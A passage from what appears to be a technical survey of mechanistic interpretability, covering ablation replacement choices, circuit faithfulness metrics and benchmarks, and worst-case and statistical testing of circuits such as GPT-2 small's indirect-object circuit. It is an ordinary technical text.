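Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, added a fifth option, which is to replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They argue that replacing an output can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the input, and the effect of that deletion is what an ablation should measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that later components treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

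The constant that minimises damage also minimises spoofing, because no replacement that ignores the input can do less expected damage. Any such replacement amounts to a draw from some collection of constants, so its expected damage is the average of the damage those constants do, which can't be lower than the damage done by the best of them. No formula gives the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

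They measured the damage, as KL divergence from the intact model, for each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task:

| Replacement | Damage from the best constant as a share of damage from this replacement (median component) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11% |
| Value on a random other input | 18% |
| Average over counterfactual inputs | 32% |
| Average over the task's inputs | 33% |
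| Value on a counterfactual input | 89% |

If this explanation is right, spoofing causes about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component. Whole circuits showed the same pattern. For circuits of 1,000 edges (connections between components), replacing the rest of the model with optimised constants gave a KL divergence 32% lower than using counterfactual values, 62% lower than using averages, and 88% lower than resampling.

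The choice of replacement also changed how Li and Janson judged the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under the other replacements, an automatic search found smaller circuits with about 85% less damage than the hand-built one. With optimised constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson conclude that the hand-built circuit was nearly right and that spoofing had hidden this. It's also possible that a lenient test makes good and mediocre circuits harder to tell apart.

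*Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling instead. A component may never produce zero or its average output, so substituting either can have unpredictable effects on later layers. A constant also removes variation that the model may depend on. Suppose a model normally relies on a component whose average output is zero, but switches to a backup when that component outputs zero. Setting the output to zero or to its average activates the backup, so the component looks useless. Substituting the component's output from another input doesn't activate the backup, so performance drops.

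Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, defend using averages as the baseline. At OpenAI, they trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple Python tasks with a loss of 0.15. They set everything outside the circuit to its average over the training data. They acknowledge that this is a weaker test than resampling, which they found much harder to satisfy in early experiments. But they argue that unnatural values should hurt a circuit far more often than help it, so averages are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

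That seems plausible as a general rule, but it has exceptions, at least when the baseline is zero. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" kept 70% of Llama-3B's accuracy when all the other heads were set to zero. Removing the same set from the intact model lowered accuracy by only about 6%. The paper suggests redundancy and the removal of interfering heads as possible explanations.

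Gao and colleagues also fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits before measuring loss, because their pruned circuits were often badly calibrated. They were unsure whether this was principled. In the toy example, just multiplying the program's logits by about 1.8 would lower its loss to the model's, raising loss recovered from 74% to 100% without changing the program's rules.

Researchers disagree about replacements partly because they claim different things about a circuit. If the claim is that the components outside the circuit don't matter, then any value they normally produce should work as a replacement, and resampling is the right test. If the claim is only that the task doesn't need the information those components carry, a well-chosen constant is a fairer test, and a circuit can pass it but fail under resampling.

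### How far these choices moved published scores

In 2024 it became clear that such details could decide whether a published circuit looked good or bad. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that go into an ablation test:

- the size of the units, such as heads or single neurons
- whether to overwrite a component's whole output or only the connection to one later component
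- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to corrupt a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues mainly examined the circuit of Wang and colleagues, who had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole components with averages at particular token positions. Scores rose substantially when Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead. Scores were lower with resampled values than with averages, and lower when they ablated at every position rather than at particular ones. Cutting specific connections at specific positions, the version closest to the original hypothesis, gave a median well above 100%.

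Smaller details also affected the score. It depended on the order in which the sentence named the two people, and it rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores. For example, if the model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the ratios is 538%, because the second ratio has a denominator of only 0.1. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, some of which scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

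Two other circuits were just as sensitive. One completes Python documentation in a four-layer model, and its connections scored much better with averages than with resampling. The other, in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With every component set to its average, the model's accuracy is about 33%, which is chance. With values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, its accuracy is 0%, because those values carry the wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% when tested with such values. Miller and colleagues note that its discoverers had only wanted to find where recall happens, so the result doesn't refute them.

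Resampling and zeroing can disagree about whether a connection matters, as they do in a compiled model whose workings were known. The model reports the proportion of x's so far. One of its connections carries only position information, which is the same on every input of a given length. The connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zeroing, which destroys it. An earlier comparison included the connection in the true circuit, so three automatic methods, all based on resampling, scored worse for missing it. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by resampling and had all three methods work on connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

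They conclude that the replacement value partly defines the task. Ablating with zeros makes sense if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name comes next. Ablating with averages over similar sentences leaves that decision intact and tests only the choice between names. Comparing two circuit scores therefore requires knowing how each team did its ablations.

### Benchmarks and practice since 2025

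One response was to fix the choices in a benchmark. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), supplies the tasks, the models and a counterfactual partner for every input. Everything outside a circuit is set to the value it has when the model runs on the partner. The score is normalised faithfulness, where m is the logit difference between the correct answer and the partner's correct answer.

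The benchmark ranks methods for finding circuits, so it tests each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. A component included whole counts as all its outgoing connections. With f(Cₖ) for the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and zero is best. Mueller and colleagues separated them because "faithfulness" was being used to mean both finding the components that help performance and finding everything that affects it, for better or worse.

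In the toy model, leaving the suppressing head out of the circuit raises CPR, because the circuit then favors the right answer more strongly, but it worsens CMD. In the benchmark's 2025 competition, one standard method had a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The two scores must come from different circuits, because a curve that averages 1.85 lies at least 0.85 from 1 on average. The circuits that do the task best are evidently not the ones that best match the model. The same method reached a CPR of 3.20 in Gemma-2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry in the competition, reported values up to 5.7 while tuning its settings. Circuits with scores this high are poor approximations of the model, because they favor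 the right answer far more strongly than it does.

The benchmark's score joins the measured points with straight lines, and the two largest circuit sizes are 50% and 100% of the model's connections. A method that recovers nothing until every connection is back therefore gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits get a CMD of about 0.7 to 0.75. Half the total weight falls on circuits with more than half of the model's connections, which hardly anyone would call explanations.

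*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) shows that this weighting can reverse a ranking. It compares two faithfulness curves for a subject–verb agreement task. The first rose from the smallest circuits onward. The second stayed at zero until the circuit included about 1% of the components, then overshot the model. The second curve scored better on both of the benchmark's measures, with a CPR of 1.01 against 0.94 and a CMD of 0.05 against 0.06. The paper's own circuit recognition score spaces sizes logarithmically, which gives small circuits more weight, and counts any value above 1 as 1. On that score, the first curve did better, with 0.76 against 0.59.

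Capping the score creates a new problem, as their own results show, because the capped score doesn't penalize overshooting. On the benchmark, a method called Matryoshka Attribution beat theirs on both CPR and the new score. But it overshot so much that its CMD averaged about 0.92 over twelve combinations of model and task, which is worse than a method that recovers nothing, while theirs averaged about 0.24. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting several summaries, and CMD should be one of them for anyone who wants an approximation of the model.

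A benchmark's fixed rules also favour methods designed around them. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits discovered with counterfactual values scored better than those discovered with averages or optimised constants. They expected this because the benchmark tests circuits with counterfactual values. For one method on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, CMD was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimised constants.

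Deciding what counts as part of the circuit remains a large source of error. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task. Their search removed a connection if resampling it raised the KL divergence from the model by less than a threshold. They tested each circuit twice, once keeping only the selected connections and once keeping every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test, which they describe as the more common practice. A score from the second test mostly describes a much larger circuit than the one reported.

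Their results also show that two measures of agreement can be only loosely related. In the three largest models, the circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, but the KL divergences at the chosen thresholds were 0.29–0.50 nats, several times the toy program's 0.08.

Outside the benchmark, practice still varies. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between a corrupted and a clean run, and it reports values above 100% without clipping them. Li and Subramani set components to zero and count correct top answers, then repeat the experiments with averages and reach the same conclusions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) holds a set of heads fixed in an "operator audit" and reports how their measured effect changes with the replacement. Checks like these take little work compared with finding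 the circuit, and they can matter. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a standard method that ablates one head at a time scored 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with averages.

Some differences between scores are sampling noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates this noise by scoring the same circuit on two random resamples of the test set. For circuits with 5% of the connections, the noise floors were between 2.8 and 7.5 percentage points on sequence-completion tasks and higher on some others. A circuit that scores 87% on such a test may therefore be no better than one that scores 82%.

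## Choosing the inputs on which to compare

A larger test set reduces sampling noise, but the average score can still hide a failure on rare inputs. Suppose the toy model's input has two earlier A's with different successors, as in "A B … A C … A". The Python version of the copying head attends only to the most recent match, whereas the model's head might divide its attention between B and C. If the KL divergence is 1 nat on inputs like this, which make up one in twenty, and 0.03 nats on the rest, the average is about 0.08 nats. An approximation that was slightly wrong on every input could get the same score.

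Researchers have looked for hidden gaps like this by testing inputs that the model gets wrong, testing inputs unlike those used to build the approximation, and searching directly for the worst cases. They have also worked out how many inputs are needed for a reliable score.

### The indirect-object circuit

Much of this work uses the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 small. Its Mary-and-John task is known as indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary the indirect object. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, list the circuit's 26 heads in seven groups, each of which the circuit keeps at only one position:

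| Group | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Token after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Attend to the token after the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Subject-inhibition | 4 | Last token | Read that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
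| Name mover | 3 | Last token | Attend to a name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last token | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last token | Copy names if the name movers are missing |

The explanation covers only the names and leaves out the place and the object that John gives away, and this omission turns out to matter.

### Inputs the model gets wrong

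This circuit explains how GPT-2 small finds the right name. Zhang and colleagues asked whether it also explains the model's mistakes. They ran the model on 100,000 prompts and counted only the logits of the two names, so the model was wrong whenever it preferred the subject. This happened 884 times. (The error rate depends heavily on which answers are allowed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model and task, presumably because it counts any other top token as a mistake.)

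They then ran several circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 prompts that the model got right, and calculated two scores:

- **Correct agreement** is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives.
- **Error agreement** is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives. A different wrong answer doesn't count.

With averages in place of everything outside the circuit, the results were:

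| Circuit | Size | Normalised faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The last three circuits come from automatic methods. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal barely raises the KL divergence from the model. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning trains a gate on each connection. The objective in all three was to match the model's whole output distribution, so it did not favour the right answer.

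Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half the model's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer because they usually give the right answer where the model gives the wrong one. Match accuracy barely reflects this failure. From the figures above, the hand-built circuit gives the model's answer on about 98.8% of all prompts, while a rule that always outputs the name that occurs once would score 99.1% and requires no knowledge of the model.

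The choice of replacement values affects how often the circuit agrees with the model, but agreement on errors stays below agreement on correct answers. With values from other inputs, the hand-built circuit reproduces more of the model's errors (40.6%) but fewer of its correct answers (91.2%). With optimised constants, it reproduces nearly all the correct answers but only 10% of the errors. The highest agreement on errors in any of these tests was 51.4%, for EAP-IG with values from other inputs.

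Results were more mixed on tasks where the model errs more often. In one, a four-layer model completes Python documentation by choosing among 14 argument names, and it is wrong about 35% of the time. A hand-built circuit of eight heads reproduced 77.1% of the model's right answers but only 35.8% of its errors, while a circuit found with EAP-IG reproduced 65.6% of the right answers and 69.4% of the errors. A circuit can therefore reproduce errors about as often as right answers, though the EAP-IG circuit reproduces neither especially well.

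### Are the errors just rare, or just close?

If errors are rare, a circuit can score well in a search without reproducing them. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on a set of science questions that Gemma-2 answers wrongly 38% of the time. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still reproduced 80.3% of the right answers but only 54.4% of the wrong ones. On the indirect-object task, they reran ACDC with half the total weight on errors. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. A search on 500 errors and 500 right answers gave 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on right answers. Rarity seems to be part of the explanation, but both ways of correcting for it lowered agreement on right answers.

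Another possibility is that the model's errors are mostly close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. To check, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer whose gap between the model's top two logits was within 0.1 of the error's. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors. In these pairs, the hand-built circuit reproduced 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the errors, so close calls explain very little of the difference between these rates. They explain much more for a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1's connections, tested on the same science questions. After matching, its agreement on right answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below its 54.9% agreement on errors.

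### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues next tried to repair the hand-built circuit. They allowed any of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at any of 25 positions, such as "second occurrence of the subject" or "three tokens before the end". That gives 3,600 combinations, of which the circuit already had 26. The search worked in rounds:

1. Estimate from gradients which additions would help most.
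2. Run the most promising ones, alone and in groups, on all the training prompts.
3. Keep the addition with the best score. The score rewards error agreement, and it penalises both extra heads and any loss of correct agreement beyond half a percentage point.
4. Remove earlier additions that no longer help.

The final circuit has 63 additional head-and-position combinations, so it is more than three times the size of the original. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, it compares with the original as follows:

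| | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Error agreement | 14.2% | 75.1% |
| Correct agreement | 99.3% | 98.9% |

The extended circuit reproduces 137 more errors and 106 fewer right answers. Match accuracy over all prompts rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, so a researcher tracking only that number would have had no reason to triple the circuit's size. On another 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the search was meant to allow.

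Adding that many heads might help regardless of which heads they were, but random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%. The extended circuit might also have become more likely to name the subject in general. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a constant to the subject's logit in the original circuit, chosen to match the extension's correct agreement. This raised error agreement to only 20.4%. Taking replacement values from prompts that the model gets wrong also raised error agreement, but a constant shift towards the subject did at least as well.

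The restored heads also help explain some of the mistakes. In one prompt, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, but the model answers "Courtney". Restored heads carry information about the object to the subject-inhibition heads, which makes them less effective at steering the name movers away from the subject. When Zhang and colleagues copied only the changed inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts. When they replaced the information about the object with the information for "snack", the extended circuit answered 107 correctly. Holding the inhibition signal fixed during that replacement undid 68 of those corrections. Less commonly, five first-layer heads cause errors by changing how the correct name is represented, which accounts for 35 of the errors on its own.

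This is good evidence that the original circuit left out something real. But most of the 63 additions don't have clear roles like those in the table of head groups, so the better approximation is also harder to understand.

### Inputs unlike those behind the approximation

An approximation built from one set of inputs may capture only what the model does on that set. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on 200,000 strings containing 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep. The models learned to count the depth in the first layer and to find the matching open bracket in the second. They were perfect on bracket patterns from training and nearly perfect on new patterns, but scored about 75% on strings nested more deeply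 than those in training.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's queries and keys. One method, singular value decomposition, keeps only the directions along which these vectors vary most. Another replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster. Both the directions and the clusters came from 1,000 training strings. With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model reproduced nearly all the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. It disagreed with the original considerably more often on new patterns, usually because it was wrong where the original was right. It seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed on unfamiliar strings.

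The third simplification put all the attention on the highest-scoring token and used no data. It matched the model on new patterns but did slightly better on more deeply nested strings, so anyone relying on it would have overestimated the model's performance there.

A repeat of the experiment used four-layer models that predict the next character of Java code. Simplified heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but no worse on Java with deeper nesting. The gap was largest for tasks that require exact copying. Simplifying a single head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

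Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) offer a likely reason in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a small network to report two facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard fact was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy fact accounted for far more of the variation in its internal vectors. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters, separated entirely by the easy fact. A simplification that keeps only the directions with the most variation would therefore discard the hard fact first, although the network uses both equally.

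These were small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one head or layer at a time. Later studies found similar failures in circuits from larger models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares circuits found on different versions of the same task, such as stories with two people and with three. It covers 136 pairs of versions in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. Each circuit worked on the other version, to within sampling noise, in only 43 pairs. Only one of the two circuits did in 86 pairs, and neither did in seven. One Qwen circuit for recalling which object is in which box had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first object in the prompt, but 0.27 when it was about the eighth.

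Mixing different kinds of input doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a high score on the mixture doesn't show that the model handles them all in the same way. The same study searched for a single circuit on an even mixture of addition and object-in-box questions. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, as good as or better than the circuits found on each task alone. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the mixed circuit probably contains two separate mechanisms. About 98% of its connections came from one or both of the single-task circuits.

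Even prompts for a single task can use different circuits. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt. In GPT-2 the circuits fell into groups by which name came first, and in Pythia by smaller differences in wording. A circuit averaged over all the prompts may not describe what the model does on any one of them.

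The indirect-object circuit also fails in the opposite direction, by doing too well. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested it on prompts that repeat both names, for example by mentioning that Mary was happy before John gives her the drink. The published explanation, which discards any repeated name, would leave no answer here. GPT-2 small still favours Mary, with about 89% confidence, and the circuit favours her even more:

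| Mentions of Mary | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The ablation causes this, because it keeps the output of the repeat-detecting heads only at the second "John" and replaces it with averages everywhere else. The circuit therefore can't detect that "Mary" is also repeated, and it steers away from "John" every time. The full model detects both repeats, so its prediction is less confident. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these prompts, they found the same heads with additional connections from the other tokens.

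For programs, the natural version of this test is to use longer inputs, as Huang and colleagues did when they decompiled small models. It makes sense to test any approximation on inputs where the proposed explanation predicts something surprising, because a simpler rule may predict the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

### Worst cases

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which a circuit disagrees most with its model. They tested the indirect-object circuit, a circuit for the Python documentation task, and a "greater-than" circuit. The last completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where the next two digits should be higher than 94.

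For each task they took 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts, whose values they substituted for everything outside the circuit. They ran all one million pairs and recorded the KL divergence from the model. In the original studies, the replacement prompt matched the real one in certain details, such as the place and the object. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso dropped this restriction for their main test, since the explanation of the indirect-object circuit doesn't involve places or objects. They also reported results with the restriction in place:

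| Circuit | Replacement prompt | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Python documentation | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With matched replacements, the indirect-object circuit looks reasonable on average, but its worst case is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The prompts that cause such failures look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house, and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model predicts "Stephen" as the recipient, while the circuit strongly predicts "Jacob".

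Without matching, even the mean is large. In the worst prompt, Sean gives a basketball to Tiffany. The model's top prediction is "Tiffany" by more than five logits, but the circuit's top two are "them" and "the". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that kisses and necklaces were common among the worst cases, and they guess that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. However, four of the ten worst prompts are about basketballs. Zhang and colleagues later found that the object affects the subject-inhibition heads, which makes it more plausible that the circuit is missing something about objects. The prompts included only eight objects, so the circuit could be worse on others.

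The replacement prompt can also cause a failure. In seven of the ten worst cases for the documentation circuit, the replacement prompt was the same function definition, with a parameter called `file`. The circuit usually output "file", a word that didn't occur in the real prompt.

The greater-than circuit held up much better. Its top answer matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases from the main test. These cases also had a predictable explanation. If the year ends in 94, only five answers are possible, but the replacement prompts all ended in 01, which allows nearly any answer.

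A maximum always depends on how long someone searches, so a high percentile is easier to compare between studies. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show how many prompts it takes to put an upper limit on one. Draw n prompts independently, sort the divergences from smallest to largest, and take the one at position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a small safety margin. This value is below the true percentile p only if at least k of the prompts fall below that percentile. The number that do so follows a binomial distribution, which gives

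P(the limit holds) = P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1)

With 1,049 prompts and a margin of 0.005, for example, the sixth-largest divergence is an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% probability. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% probability requires 31,236 prompts at a margin of 0.0005. The paper's own million pairs count as only about 1,000 independent samples for this purpose, because they reuse the same prompts.

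Sampling can't rule out a larger disagreement among the remaining 1% or 0.1% of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use verification software to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a set amount for every input within a given distance of a test case. So far they have done this for vision models, where they found that tiny changes to an image could make circuits found by sampling disagree with the model. The method would be harder to apply usefully to language, because most small changes to a token's embedding don't correspond to any text.

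### How many inputs are enough

The number of inputs needed to estimate an average depends on how the researcher decides when to stop. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a method that still works when researchers watch the results as they come in. It applies to any score between 0 and 1, averaged over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, such as which replacement prompts to use.

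If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability 1 − δ, the true average lies within

± √( log(2/δ) / 2n )

of the measured one. At 95% confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points takes 738 tests and a margin of 1 point takes 18,445. But this doesn't hold for someone who checks the score every hundred tests and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck.

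Asiaee's simplest solution is to divide the permitted error probability, δ, among all possible stopping points. The nth check gets δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²), and these shares never add up to more than δ, however long the experiment runs. Using δₙ in place of δ keeps the interval valid at every step, but makes it wider. After 2,000 tests, the margin is 7 points instead of 3.

A more efficient version treats each possible value m of the true average as a claim to bet against. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each test:

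new capital = old capital × (1 + λ(score − m))

The stake λ depends only on earlier results. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out any m against which the capital reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval. When the scores vary little, it takes few tests to rule out wrong values. For the indirect-object task, the margin after 2,000 tests was about half a percentage point.

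Asiaee used this method on indirect-object circuits with 3 to 13 heads. Each test ran GPT-2 small on a corrupted prompt, restored the circuit's heads to their values on the clean prompt, and measured how much of the logit difference this recovered. The average recovery was between 96% and 97% for every circuit. For the largest circuit, 102 tests were enough to certify an average of at least 90%, and 357 were enough for 95%. With the simpler intervals, certifying 90% took 1,875 tests, and 2,000 tests weren't enough for 95%.

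The method also allows researchers to concentrate on interventions that have caused trouble. Suppose one replacement prompt in ten contains a parameter called `file`, and a circuit agrees with the model on half the tests that use such prompts and on all the others. Its true average is 95%. If the researcher devotes 30% of tests to `file` prompts and draws the rest at random, `file` prompts make up 37% of the total, and the raw average falls to 81.5%. Asiaee corrects for this by multiplying each score by a weight:

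weight = probability under the stated distribution / probability under the sampling used

Weighting `file` prompts by 0.27 and the rest by 1.43 brings the expected average back to 95%. Drawing some of the tests from the original distribution keeps the weights from becoming very large. The researcher can change the sampling after every result, but must settle it before seeing the next score.

Concentrating tests on likely failures is better for finding them than for certifying a high average. In an experiment on a small image classifier, it raised the number of tests needed for a certificate from 64 to 131.

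The guarantee covers the average score over the stated distributions, no matter when the researcher stops. It assumes that the inputs themselves are drawn at random, so a researcher who also searches for difficult prompts would have to weight those as well. It applies to one circuit chosen in advance. To pick the best of K circuits, Asiaee suggests testing each with an error probability of δ/K.

An approximation can have a high certified average and still fail in any of the ways described above. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on 0.9% of indirect-object prompts, so a circuit that reproduced none of these errors could have a certified match accuracy of 99%. Asiaee's recovery score also counts anything above 100% as 100%, so it can't detect a circuit that outperforms the model. Agreement also depends on the stated interventions. One simplified image classifier agreed with the original 99%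 of the time when the tests swapped a tenth of its internal units between images, and 69% of the time when they swapped half.

The certificate also doesn't cover uncertainty about which circuit to test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled their data 100 times, repeated the whole search each time, and often got substantially different circuits. This is partly because a connection's effect varies widely between prompts, even when measured exactly. Méloux et al. recommend reporting how much the circuits overlap across resamples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a search method whose circuits overlap at least as much as those from EAP-IG. The method still runs a separate search for each sentence template, because different templates activate different circuits.

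## Measuring the error of each component

Even a certified average doesn't show which component causes a disagreement. But every component adds its output to the residual stream, so we can use simple arithmetic to divide a gap between two sets of logits among the components. We can also see errors that cancel in the total.

### Splitting a gap in logits

A token's logit is the dot product of the final stream with that token's row in the unembedding matrix U. Write u_B and u_C for the rows of B and C, and yₖ for the output of component k, counting the embedding as a component. Without layer normalisation,

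logit of B − logit of C = Σₖ (u_B − u_C) · yₖ

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit difference. If the approximation supplies ŷₖ where the model has yₖ, subtracting one sum from the other gives

gap = Σₖ (u_B − u_C) · (yₖ − ŷₖ)

In a real transformer, the final layer normalisation divides the stream by a number σ before the unembedding. If both runs use the model's σ, every term shrinks or grows by the same factor and the split stays exact. If the approximation's run computes its own divisor, σ̂, there is an extra term. With mₖ and aₖ for the undivided contributions in the model and the approximation,

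gap = Σₖ (mₖ − aₖ) / σ + (1/σ − 1/σ̂) Σₖ aₖ

Suppose the undivided contributions add up to 2.0 in the model and 1.0 in the approximation, σ is 1, and σ̂ is 0.8 because the approximation's stream is smaller. The logit difference is then 2.0 in the model and 1.25 in the approximation. The gap of 0.75 is the sum of 1.0 from the components and −0.25 from the change of scale. The −0.25 can't be assigned to any single component, so the simplest choice is to fix the divisor at the model's value.

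The toy model has no layer normalisation. On the input "A B … A", its logit difference of 2.0 and the two-rule program's 1.0 split like this:

| Component | Model | Program | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (direct path) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Previous-token head | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Copying head | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Suppressing head | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The net gap of 1.0 conceals 2.4 of absolute error, because the missing suppressing head hides part of the copying rule's shortfall.

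Because of this cancellation, a correct repair can look harmful. Adding an exact copy of the suppressing head and changing nothing else would lower the program's logit difference to 0.3 and widen the gap to 1.7. Correcting the copying rule first would give a difference of 2.6, which is 0.6 too high, and then adding the suppressing head would bring it to 1.9. A researcher who kept only changes that improved output agreement would therefore keep the suppressing head if they tried it after correcting the copying rule, but reject it if they tried it first.

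The total absolute error depends on how finely we divide the model into components. If we count the two second-layer heads as one component, its gap is 0.9, and the total absolute error falls from 2.4 to 1.0 even though the program is the same. The error also depends on which pair of tokens we choose, since a head that separates B from C may do nothing to separate B from D. We can compare two approximations on this measure only if we use the same components and the same tokens for both.

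With many inputs, it helps to look at squares. The square of the net gap equals the sum of the squared component gaps plus twice the product of every pair. In the toy example,

1.0 = (0.01 + 2.56 + 0.49) + 2 × (0.16 − 0.07 − 1.12)

The last product, −1.12, comes from the copying and suppressing heads. If it stays strongly negative when averaged over many inputs, their errors cancel systematically, and the approximation will probably score worse on inputs where only one of the heads is active.

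### What the split leaves out

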